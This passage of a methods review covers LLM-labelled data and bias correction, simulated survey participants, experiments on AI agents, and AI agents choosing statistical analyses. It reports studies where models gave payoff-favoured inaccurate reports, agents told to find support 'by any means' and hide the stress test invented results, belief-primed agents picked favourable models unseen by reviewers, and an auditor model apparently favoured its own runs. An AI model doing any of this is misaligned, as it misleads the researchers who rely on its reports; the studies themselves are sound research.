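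Card also questions the hypotheses, only 48% of which used information that came with the dataset, such as the author's sex or party. The team generated the others, for instance by separating texts that contain a certain word from those that don't. The word can influence the LLM's label, so errors may differ more between the two groups than in a typical study. The team included one random split of the texts, where any systematic difference is impossible, and Card regrets that they made so little use of it. Using it more would have given a false-positive rate that nobody could attribute to small real effects.

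The human labels may have made the measured risk too high or too low. The team removed every text on which human labellers disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than they are in practice. But many of the tasks had only one human label per text, so nobody knows how reliable those labels are, and any human mistake that the LLM avoided would be counted as an LLM error.

The models are old as well. The newest are GPT-4o, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, and the team limited replies to 20 tokens, which left no room for the step-by-step reasoning that current models use. A model from late 2026 would probably make fewer errors, but it is hard to guess how many fewer from these results because the gains from size shrank as the models grew. The risk fell by 14 points between the 1B and 8B Llama models, and by only 5 between 8B and 70B.

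Baumann and colleagues ran a regression to find out what predicts a wrong conclusion, and reported that prompt choices account for less than 1% of the explained variance. This does not show that prompt wording is harmless. The regression explained only 15% of the total variance, and the only prompt features it included were whether the prompt contained examples and whether it was short or detailed, so it could not detect the effect of a particular wording. In the same study, the best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than 10 points in F1 score on average.

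None of these objections accounts for a false-positive rate of 26% or more for single configurations. The exact rate may differ for other tasks and models, but an excess this large makes it unsafe to put raw LLM labels into a significance test.

### Correcting the estimate with human labels

Researchers can remove the bias if people label a random sample of the same texts. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). The researcher calculates a result from the LLM's labels, uses the human-labeled sample to estimate the error in that result, and subtracts it.

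Suppose an LLM labels 10,000 posts and marks 30% of them as hostile. People check a random sample of 500. In that sample, the LLM marked 32% as hostile and the people marked 26%, so the LLM's figure is 6 points too high. The corrected estimate is

30% − (32% − 26%) = 24%

The human labels alone would give 26%. The corrected figure is lower because the LLM labeled a larger share of posts hostile in the sample (32%) than in the whole collection (30%), which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many hostile posts.

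The margin of error depends on how often the LLM and the people disagree about individual posts. Suppose that only the LLM marked a post as hostile in 10% of the checked posts, and only the people did so in 4%. The LLM's label minus the human label is then +1 for 10% of the posts, −1 for 4% and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.14 − 0.06², or 0.1364, and the variance of the LLM's labels is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The 95% margin is

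1.96 × √(0.1364/500 + 0.21/10,000) = 3.4 points

With the 500 human labels alone, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74/500), or 3.8 points. The 10,000 LLM labels therefore improve precision about as much as 155 extra human labels would.

A less accurate LLM would have made things worse. If only the LLM had marked 16% of the checked posts as hostile and only the people 10%, the corrected estimate would still be 24%, but with a margin of 4.5 points. Angelopoulos and co-authors solved this problem in *PPI++* (2023) by giving the LLM's labels a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 ignores them, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the main example the best weight is about 0.6, and the estimate becomes

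26% + 0.6 × (30% − 32%) = 24.8%

with a margin of 2.9 points. The LLM labels are now worth about 370 extra human labels.

Egami and colleagues take a different route to the same goal, which they call design-based supervised learning. They correct the label of each text and then run an ordinary regression on the corrected labels. The corrected label is

Ỹ = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

where g is a prediction of the human label based on the LLM's label and other information about the text, Y is the human label, R is 1 if a person checked the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher would select that text for checking. In the example, π is 500/10,000, or 0.05, so each checked post stands for 20 posts. If the prediction for a checked post is 0.7 and the human label is 0, the corrected label is 0.7 − 20 × 0.7, or −13.3. That number means nothing for a single post, but the errors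 cancel out over the whole collection.

This works however biased the LLM is, as long as the researcher knows π for every text and π is never zero. If she checks only the posts that look doubtful to her, the guarantee no longer holds.

In confidence-driven inference, people check more of the texts that the LLM is likely to label wrongly. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, ask the LLM how confident it is in each label and train a small model to predict the LLM's errors from its answers. They use these predictions to select texts for checking, then adjust for the unequal selection probabilities. In tests on politeness, stance and political bias, the method needed over 25% fewer human labels for the same precision. It depends on the LLM's stated confidence matching its accuracy, which it did in those three tests. Baumann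 and colleagues found a much poorer match across their 37 tasks, and in their results, how texts were selected made little difference.

Researchers can also improve the correction by using the LLM's full probabilities instead of only its most likely label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this can change how precise the corrected regression is. A post that the model gives a 51% probability of being hostile then no longer counts the same as one it gives 99%.

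*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* lists free software for these corrections. Some of it handles errors only in a regression's outcome variable, so a researcher who uses LLM labels as an explanatory variable needs a package that covers that case, such as dsl for R.

All these methods assume that the human labels are correct. If the labellers misunderstand the task, the correction moves the estimate towards their mistake. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, found that on management research tasks, experts agreed with one another more than crowd workers did, by 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Rewriting the labelling guidelines over several rounds raised the agreement between LLMs and people by 0.1 to 0.5. The choice of labellers and guidelines is therefore another researcher degree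 of freedom, although it is expensive to exploit.

### The price in missed effects

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. They combined three ways of selecting texts for checking with three ways of using the human labels: alone, with uncorrected LLM labels, or with LLM labels and a correction. For the methods that used LLM labels, they also compared three ways of choosing the model.

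Mixing human and LLM labels without a correction gave a false-positive rate of 30% or more, compared with around 10% for 100 human labels alone. With the same number of human labels, confidence-driven inference lowered the rate to the nominal 5%, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. But the corrected methods missed real effects far more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points.

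The example of the 10,000 posts shows why. Suppose the posts are split evenly between two parties, people check 250 posts per party, and the LLM makes the same errors for both. The table gives the 95% margins.

| Method | Share of hostile posts | Difference between the parties |
|---|---|---|
| LLM labels, uncorrected | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 500 human labels alone | 3.8 points | 7.7 points |
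| Full correction | 3.4 points | 6.7 points |
| Correction with a weight of 0.6 | 2.9 points | 5.8 points |

If the parties truly differ by 5 points, a test on the human labels alone will miss the difference about 75% of the time, and a test with the weighted correction about 60% of the time. The uncorrected test will rarely miss it, but its margin of 1.8 points excludes labelling bias, so it will also detect differences that do not exist whenever the LLM's errors are unequal. Much of the apparent loss of power from correction is therefore not real, because the uncorrected test was never as precise as it appeared. A corrected estimate should be judged against the human labels alone, as Card argues about a similar comparison.

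The evidence conflicts on whether using LLM labels is better than relying on a sample of human labels alone. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, 1,000 human labels without any LLM gave an overall risk of about 20%, lower on average than any method that used LLM labels. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared two corrections on four datasets with labels from four models, repeating each test 250 times. On average, both corrections came closer than the human sample alone to the result that human labels for every text would have given. Prediction-powered inference gave a small, steady improvement. Design-based supervised learning gave a larger improvement on average, but it did worse than the human labels alone on one dataset, and the team could not find out why.

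The two studies measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the target. Baumann and colleagues counted how often a test reached the correct conclusion about significance at the 0.05 level, and a modest gain in precision changes few of those conclusions.

The number of human labels matters too. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues used at least 200 because the corrections became unstable below that, while Baumann and colleagues used as few as 25. Card describes a parallel study by Eddie Yang, Yaosheng Xu and others in which design-based supervised learning became worthwhile for most studies only at around 800 to 1,000 human labels.

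Theory suggests that fewer human labels should be enough. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the weighted correction beats n human labels alone if the correlation between predicted and human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2). The threshold is 0.2 for 27 checked texts and 0.1 for 102. Most LLMs that a researcher would consider using should exceed it, so the poor results of Baumann and colleagues remain a puzzle, as Card also says.

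Until someone solves this problem, a researcher with a few hundred human labels has good reason to report the human-only estimate next to the corrected one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that experts label 5% to 10% of the texts, but a percentage is a poor guide because precision depends mainly on the number of texts they label. In a collection of 1,000 texts, 5% is only 50.

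### Searching among corrected results

A correction makes each configuration's result valid on its own. It does not stop a researcher from trying several and choosing the one she prefers. Suppose she tries another prompt on the 10,000 posts, and with this one the LLM marks 31% of all the posts as hostile but only 29% of the checked ones. With the same weight of 0.6, the corrected estimate is

26% + 0.6 × (31% − 29%) = 27.2%

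If the margin is again 2.9 points, the interval runs from 24.3% to 30.1%, compared with 21.9% to 27.7% for the first prompt. Depending on which prompt she chooses, she can therefore report that the share is significantly below 30% or that it is not, with the same human labels and a valid correction both times.

The human labels limit how much she can change the estimate by searching over prompts. If the LLM labels had zero weight, every prompt would give 26%. A higher weight makes better use of a good LLM, but it also gives the choice of prompt more influence on the estimate, so she can gain more by searching. As with uncorrected tests, each extra configuration she tries can raise her chance of a false positive.

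The correction's guarantee also depends on how she chose the configuration. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the labelling rule is independent of the data in the study, and picking a prompt because of its corrected result breaks that assumption. Choosing the most accurate model can break it too. If she picks the model that best matches her 500 human labels and then uses the same labels to correct it, she will underestimate its errors, because she chose it partly for happening to do well on those posts.

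Song and colleagues call a stronger version of this mistake "double-dipping" and demonstrate it with a model that predicts house prices from satellite images. When they trained the model on the same houses they used for the correction, the confidence intervals were too narrow.

She can avoid double-dipping by choosing the configuration on some of the human-labelled posts and using the rest for the correction, though this leaves fewer posts for the correction. She could still repeat the whole procedure until she likes the answer. Baumann and colleagues tested their 21 methods only against accidental errors, so their study cannot show how often a deliberate search would still succeed after correction. To rule out such a search, she has to commit to a configuration in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes doing so for a model that has not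 been released yet.

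## Simulated participants and experiments on AI agents

In some studies, the data are the LLM's own replies rather than its labels for texts that people wrote. Some researchers use a model in place of people in surveys or experiments, and treat its answers as evidence about people. These simulated participants are also called silicon samples. Other researchers study how the model itself behaves, for example whether it cooperates, misreports facts or prefers one country to another, because AI agents now negotiate and make decisions on people's behalf.

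A simulated opinion poll is accurate if it matches what people would have said, which a researcher can check by asking some of them. A study of whether a model misreports facts for money has no outside answer to check against. The model may misreport facts in one situation and not in another, so an effect of wording that would be unwanted in the poll can be part of the finding.

### The choices in each kind of study

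Researchers who simulate people with a model choose how much detail about each person to put in the prompt: none, only age and gender, or a long profile with income, education and politics. They can ask all the questions in one request or send each one separately. In a single request, the earlier answers are in the model's context and may make later ones more consistent with them, which could create correlations that real people don't show. Researchers can also state in the prompt what each questionnaire measures or how people typically score, and they can rescale the answers to fit a known population.

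A researcher who studies the model's own behaviour invents the situation. She picks the game or dilemma, describes the stakes and names the options, so the same move can be "defect" in one study and "exploit" in another. She decides whether and in what form the agent sees earlier rounds, what tools it has and who it plays against. Vaccaro points out that researchers often rewrite the prompts after seeing the model's replies, whereas experimenters usually fix the materials for human participants before collecting data.

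### Simulating the same 85 people in 252 ways

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much such choices matter. The human data came from 85 people who had completed two questionnaires. One measured belief in a just world, the idea that people get what they deserve. The other compared gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. Cummins simulated all 85 people under each of 252 configurations, which combined nine models, several temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of grouping the questions.

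Cummins judged the simulations by three criteria. The distance in the second row measures how far the scores would have to move, on a scale from 0 to 1, to turn one distribution into the other.

| Criterion | Human data | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between real and simulated scores, just-world belief | – | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Distance from the human distribution, just-world belief | 0.05 between random halves | 0.19 on average |
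| Correlation between the two questionnaires | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

The correlation between the questionnaires averaged 0.21 across all configurations, close to the human figure. But a researcher normally runs only one configuration, and depending on which one she chose, she could report that belief in a just world correlates positively, negatively or not at all with a preference for European-Americans.

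Small changes could shift the result from one of these conclusions to another. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was given a full demographic profile and asked questions one at a time, the correlation was 0.17 at a temperature of 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5. These correlations show no trend that a researcher could use to choose a temperature.

A correlation based on 85 simulated people has a standard error of about 0.1, so noise explains some of this movement, but it cannot explain most of it. Among the 31 usable configurations at temperature zero, where repeated runs differ least, the correlations still had a standard deviation of 0.37.

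### Why a good configuration on one criterion was often poor on another

The three criteria measure different things. Shuffling the 85 real scores on a questionnaire among the people would preserve the distribution, but it would make the ranking random and remove the correlation with the other questionnaire. Adding five points to everyone's score would preserve the ranking and the correlation but shift the distribution.

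In Cummins's data, configurations that ranked people more accurately on just-world belief tended to make larger errors in estimating the correlation between the questionnaires (r = 0.24). How well a configuration reproduced one questionnaire's distribution did not significantly predict how well it reproduced the other's.

Demographic detail may explain part of the conflict. Rankings were generally better when the model had a full profile, since the profile is all it has to distinguish one person from another. But a model given someone's politics can use the same stereotype to answer both questionnaires, which would make the two scores correlate more strongly than they do in real people. Cummins did not test this explanation, but the seven configurations that came closest to the human correlation most often used little or no demographic information.

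A close match can be misleading. The best of these configurations used a small GPT-5 model, gave no demographic information and sent each questionnaire in a separate request. All 85 simulated people therefore had identical prompts, so only chance could link a person's two scores. With over 200 configurations, a few will produce a correlation near 0.26 by luck.

### The sampling-error objection

The human correlation of 0.26 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.45, so another 85 people might have given quite a different figure. The simulations may have done no worse than a second group of people would have.

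Cummins checked this by splitting the human sample in half 1,000 times and using one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 when the simulations were used to make the prediction. On average across the splits, 45% of the configurations came closer than the human half did.

Given this check, the study gives no good reason to think that a typical simulation is much worse than a human sample of about 42 people, at least for this one correlation. But 42 people are too few to estimate a correlation well, so matching them is a low standard. The check also doesn't cast doubt on the differences between configurations, because Cummins compared them all with the same 85 people. A larger human sample would have less error, but a configuration's bias would remain however many people it simulated.

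### Re-examining a published simulation

Cummins then examined one of the best-known papers on silicon samples, by Argyle and colleagues (2023). In its third study, GPT-3 was used to predict one of a real person's answers to the 2016 American National Election Studies survey from their other answers. Argyle and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of items was associated in the human data and in the simulated data, then compared the results. Cummins calculated that the two sets of associations correlated at 0.72.

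Cummins repeated the task for 500 of the respondents with 66 configurations, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the prompt style and the amount of information about each person. Thirteen configurations gave too few usable answers, partly because models refused to predict someone's gender, age or race. Among the other 53, agreement with the human data ranged from r = 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Some of these had very few complete cases, but the range was still 0.23 to 0.78 among configurations with at least 100 complete cases.

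Here too, a researcher could call either simulation the better one, depending on the criterion. The best configuration reached 0.84, well above the original's 0.72, but its associations were off by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.05 for the original.

That winning configuration used GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5, a setting many researchers would avoid because high temperatures can produce nonsense. The same model, temperature and full profile had done poorly in the first study, ranking at the 27th percentile. A configuration's success on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

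Cummins suggests choosing the configuration on half of the human data and testing it on the other half. In the first study, the best configuration on one half came within 0.003 of the human correlation, but on the other half it gave a correlation of −0.02, compared with 0.36 in the human data. In the second study, with 250 people in each half, agreement fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. The method seems to need a few hundred human respondents, and a researcher who has that many may not need the simulation.

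### What it takes to replace human answers

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's good match with the results of past studies cannot justify using it to replace people in a new one. In what the paper calls heuristic validation, a researcher shows that a model reproduces some known human results, then treats its answers to related questions as if people had given them.

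Cui, Li and Zhou repeated 156 published experiments with LLMs. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposed effects are real and that one model has both of these rates. It would produce positive results for about 16 of the real effects and 66 of the other 80, so about 20% of its positive results would be real, the same share as before the simulation. The two rates are maxima and may come from different models, and some effects that were not significant in people may be real but small. Even so, a success rate for known effects means little without the false-positive rate.

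Hullman and colleagues set two conditions for using simulated answers without correction. One is that the model's training data must not include the scenarios to which the researcher wants to generalise, because a model that has memorised some results will look better on those than on new ones. This is hard to verify for commercial models, whose makers rarely publish their training data. The 2016 election survey, for instance, is older than every model Cummins tested on it, so their training data could include it.

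The model's errors must also leave the quantity of interest unchanged. As with labelling errors, even small errors can bias a comparison if they differ between the groups. To confirm that the errors are harmless, a researcher would have to collect the human answers that the simulation was meant to replace.

Hullman and colleagues prefer to combine simulated answers with a human sample, using corrections such as prediction-powered inference, but the gains in precision have so far been small. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions, and in another project the gain was at most 14%. People's answers are hard to predict, partly because the same person may answer the same question differently on another day.

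They see less risk in using simulations to choose which study to run with people. Even then, the effects that social scientists look for are often small, so a slight bias in the model can lead them to pursue effects that do not exist. The human results used as a standard can also be unreliable. To address this, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tests simulated participants against findings that later human evidence supports.

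### Anchoring in 2,430 versions

Researchers have even more freedom when they study a model's own behaviour, as Vaccaro demonstrated with anchoring. Anchoring is the tendency of an initial number to pull a person's estimate towards it. Suppose people estimate the height of a tower after hearing either 100 or 500 metres, and their typical answers are 250 and 410 metres. The anchoring index is the difference between the answers divided by the difference between the anchors, which here is 160/400, or 0.4. Human studies usually find values between 0.3 and 0.6.

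Vaccaro combined nine models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The 2,430 resulting specifications produced anchoring indices ranging from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, where anchoring was stronger than people usually show. Depending on the specification, a researcher could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reversed anchoring.

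A researcher could present a selected result as a robustness check. Vaccaro imagines a paper that reports consistent anchoring in three models from different companies. Readers would normally find that persuasive, but each model has 270 specifications in this design. If each model showed human-like anchoring in a third of them, independently of the others, all three would show it in about 10 of the 270, and the researcher would need to publish only one. Agreement between models is good evidence only if the researcher chose the models and the other settings before seeing the results. Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for this purpose.

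The full range overstates how much of the variation is arbitrary. Anchoring may depend on the question and on how extreme the anchor is, in both models and people, so some of the spread could reflect real differences in when anchoring occurs. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether LLMs show anchoring.

### Robustness audits for simulated societies

A researcher's choices can have larger effects when agents respond to one another. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim based on simulated societies should be no stronger than its robustness checks support. Using a simulation to suggest an idea requires only modest checks, using it to explain why people become polarised requires more, and using it to recommend a policy requires the most.

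Their main evidence comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Two agents played ten rounds, and the researchers told both to be strategic and maximise their payoff. They wrote these instructions as plain prose, a bullet list or a table. In their follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a pair of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time with the prose version and 23% with the bullet list.

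The table gives the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, that each type of choice produced when two copies of a model played each other.

| Choice | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the agent's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the game's history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

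A researcher would have concluded that the format of the description hardly matters if they had tested only DeepSeek, and that most of these simulations are stable if they had varied only the format of the history.

In three of the four models, switching from prose to bullets changed cooperation more when two agents played each other than when an agent played computer opponents with fixed strategies. GPT-5.2's cooperation changed by 75 points when two agents played each other and by an average of 27 points against the fixed strategies. One defection can provoke another, so a small initial difference can grow over ten rounds. With DeepSeek, the effect was smaller when two agents played each other.

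These results are evidence about formatting only if the three descriptions mean the same thing. The scoring rule in the first paper could also have contributed. It counted an agent as defecting if its reply was still unreadable after one retry, so a format that produced more unreadable replies would have made agents appear less cooperative.

The audits' results were not fully stable. Both papers also simulated a social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions replied to and shared one another's posts. In the first paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five significantly strengthened the echo chamber, while changing how often agents became active did not. The follow-up found the opposite for the same model. Only the follow-up corrected for multiple tests, but this cannot fully explain the difference, because the estimated effect of the extra posts on one measure also fell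 from 0.030 to 0.001.

Ye and colleagues distinguish changes in results that limit a claim from those that point to a problem with the simulation. In the first paper, a network with few ties between like-minded agents produced mostly cross-party contact, while two networks with more such ties produced mostly contact within groups. Real networks differ in this way, so the result limits the claim to certain networks. Describing agents in prose or in bullet points does not reflect any difference between real people, so an effect of format points to a problem with the simulation. Ye and colleagues want researchers to make this distinction for each choice and to decide, before seeing the results, what would count as preserving the claim.

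In response to the objection that full audits cost too much, they ask researchers to check the choices most likely to affect the particular claim. That is reasonable, though their own results suggest that researchers may misjudge which choices those are. They also accept that a robust simulation can still be wrong about people, so an audit cannot replace the human data that Hullman and colleagues ask for.

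Claims in the same study can differ in how robust they are to wording. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested 26 wordings of each behavioural rule for its agents. Every wording of a rule to maximise money moved the outcome in the expected direction by more than two standard deviations. For another rule, half the wordings moved the outcome in the opposite direction, and effects ranged from −1.18 to +0.76 standard deviations. An average effect near zero would produce such a split by chance, but a researcher who used only one wording could have reported a substantial effect in either direction.

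### Claims about a model's values and honesty

Claims about what a model values are just as sensitive to researchers' choices. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), an early example, gave models a popular political quiz. Asking a small Mistral model how it "perceives" each statement, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score further left, from −3.6 to −6.0.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the deployment context described in a prompt can affect a model's preferences between countries more than the wording of the question does. Changing the context significantly shifted the rankings for 76% of 90 combinations of country and trait, while paraphrasing the question did so for 34%. A claim that a model favours one country may therefore hold for one product built on that model but not for another.

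Paraphrasing significantly changed a third of the rankings, which is too many to dismiss as incidental noise, as the paper does. The main finding, that context matters, held under both wordings, but the number of significant effects changed. In a separate test of individual decisions, context had a significant effect in 22 of 60 comparisons under the original wording and in 31 under the alternative.

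Wording can also change how often a model appears to misreport facts for gain. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) tested AI advisers whose instructions rewarded them for inaccurate reports. A small Qwen model gave the report its payoff favoured in all 120 trials when the evidence was text, and in 87 of 120 when the same kind of evidence was an image. With images, it gave that report more often when the prompt included a sentence about honesty, and also when an unpaid goal replaced the payment. The lower rate with images therefore may not mean that they make the model more honest.

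The difference between text and images might therefore have depended on a single sentence about the payoff. The study planned 2,400 more trials to test this, using five paraphrases of that sentence. The difference would count as robust only if the overall effect held and at least four of the five paraphrases gave a significant result, and as wording-sensitive if the effect held but fewer paraphrases did. The four-out-of-five threshold is arbitrary, but setting it beforehand prevented anyone from choosing a more convenient one after seeing the results.

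## AI agents that choose the analysis themselves

In the studies described so far, people planned the statistical analysis, even when a language model supplied the data. A researcher can now hand that job to an AI agent by giving it a data file and a question. The agent inspects the data, writes and runs code, looks at the results, revises its approach and writes a report.

In the chatbot study, the researcher could give an agent the judge's 400 scores and ask whether system B is better. The agent would then choose the exclusion rule, the scoring method and the test. She would still choose the agent's model, its instructions and the number of runs.

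Choosing how many times to run the agent gives a researcher a lot of freedom, even if she never asks it for anything improper. Suppose she wants to show that B is better, and one run in five on her data reaches that conclusion. Ten runs will then include at least one such conclusion about 89% of the time.

Agents analyze data fairly well when someone has chosen the method for them. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code of 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced. For the three best agents, over 85% of the estimates had the same sign as the original, and over 70% fell within the 95% confidence intervals. Other studies have let agents choose the method themselves.

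### Nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran agents 4,946 times on three questions. The first was whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, which 29 human teams had already studied. The second was whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, using data from a randomised trial. The third was whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely, using American election surveys. Each agent received the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It made all the other choices and then stated whether its analysis supported the hypothesis.

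The agents used four models and five sets of instructions, which the study calls personas. One persona was neutral, one had the agent expect the hypothesis to be false, and one had it expect the hypothesis to be true. The other two described the task as a stress test and told the agent to search exhaustively for the most favourable defensible analysis. The stronger of these also told the agent to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means and not to mention the stress test in its report.

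The conclusions varied widely. For TV news, even the analyses that passed a validity check gave estimates ranging from negative to positive. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the strongest persona than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for TV news and 66 for the programming trial. Much of this gap reflects agents following instructions, because they had been told to find support. Expecting the hypothesis to be true or false, without such an instruction, made only a modest difference. The choice of model also mattered, especially for the football and programming questions.

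Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the validity of each run by reading its full record. It rejected runs that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or failed to report uncertainty properly, and 67% of runs passed. The table shows the share it rejected.

| Agent's model | Neutral persona | Told to seek support | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 41% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 39% | 32% |
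| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 82% | 84% |

The audit therefore caught many of the forced results, but Bertran and colleagues found that it only narrowed the gap between personas. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models under test, and it rejected its own neutral runs less often than those of the other three. It may have been the best analyst, but LLM judges can also favour work from their own model family, and this design cannot separate the two explanations.

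### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether agents given different beliefs, but not told to search for a result, would reach different conclusions. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on four questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how gut bacteria relate to body mass index. For each question, 20 agents received a paragraph stating one belief and 20 received a paragraph stating the opposing belief. All were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and could see its earlier results. It then chose one of the 100 models as its finding.

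On all four questions, the agents' findings leaned towards their assigned beliefs. On the immigration question, the agents can be compared with 42 human teams that had analysed the same surveys and stated their views on immigration. The estimates from pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% as much. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship, a gap of 0.8 points remained.

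The logs show that agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and again when they picked a final model. In one case, two agents saw similar small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries, which it adjusted for in its next round. This adjustment is standard, and a referee would probably accept it.

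Beliefs had a larger effect in the study by Miao and colleagues than in the one by Bertran and colleagues, possibly because of the prompts. Miao and colleagues describe their treatment as belief alone, but they also asked each agent to recall its perspective at the start of every round and required it to fit 100 models, which gave it more to choose from than an agent that fits only a few. The difference is unlikely to come from Bertran and colleagues having fixed the quantity to estimate, because Miao and colleagues still found similar gaps when they fixed it too.

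### What the reviewers could and could not judge

Miao and colleagues had a model from a different company, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, review each of the 160 final analyses for major errors. Another agent had already repaired some faults, such as wrongly calculated standard errors. GPT-5.4 passed 137 analyses (86%), at similar rates for both sides of each question. The gaps described above come only from analyses that passed, so review did not remove the disagreement. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields then reviewed 40 of the analyses. Each analysis had three reviewers, and 31 (78%) were passed by a majority of them.

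It is less clear whether the surviving analyses were sound. The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. Chance alone would produce about the same agreement if the AI reviewer passed 86% of those 40 and the human majority passed 78%. The results show that reviewers seldom find a fatal flaw in such analyses, but they may have missed some.

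No reviewer could have detected the selection, because each saw a summary of only one of the 100 models the agent had fitted.

### The 4,392 specifications on immigration

For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues added 20 agents with no stated belief and pooled all the models that the 60 agents had fitted. Quality checks and review reduced about 6,000 specifications to 4,392. Of these, 71% gave a negative effect. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned 4.0 points, while the average confidence interval of a single analysis spanned 1.4 points. So on this question, the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than sampling did.

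The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Specifications that used the share of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative effects, while those that used the rate of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents used the rate of new arrivals more often than anti-immigration agents did.

Miao and colleagues use this collection to judge how unusual a published result is. Their m-value is

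m(t₀) = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

where t₀ is the published result and T is the result of a specification drawn at random from the collection. If 1.5% of the specifications gave a result at least as low as the published one, m is 0.03. Unlike a p-value, which takes the analysis as fixed, an m-value compares the result with other analyses of the same data.

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 results from the 42 human teams. If these were typical of the agents' collection, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. They consider this consistent with selective reporting, but there are other possible explanations. The agents' specifications had been repaired and reviewed, while the human results had not, so teams that underestimated their standard errors would look extreme even if they hadn't selected their results. Also, about a fifth of the human results came from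 types of statistical model that the agents never used.

Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, raises a more basic objection to such frequencies. She asked Claude Code to vary the analysis in one of her own papers, and it summarised the results by counting how many were significant. She argues that this count has no clear meaning because alternative analyses are not random draws from a probability distribution. Miao and colleagues say that an m-value is always relative to a stated distribution of analyses. But they set that distribution by using equal numbers of pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral agents, and a different mix could change the m-values. When the collection was rebuilt with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, m fell on the same side of 0.05 for 93% of the human results. This is good evidence that the choice of model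 mattered little, but it does not test the choice of personas.

### Mapping the choices with ForkSCOPE

Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, examined the agents' choices in more detail. They reused 207 of Bertran and colleagues' football analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their study adds no new evidence on how often agents disagree. They mapped these together with analyses from the 19 human teams, out of 31, that had shared usable code. After they removed three agent runs with missing or very short reports, 223 analyses remained.

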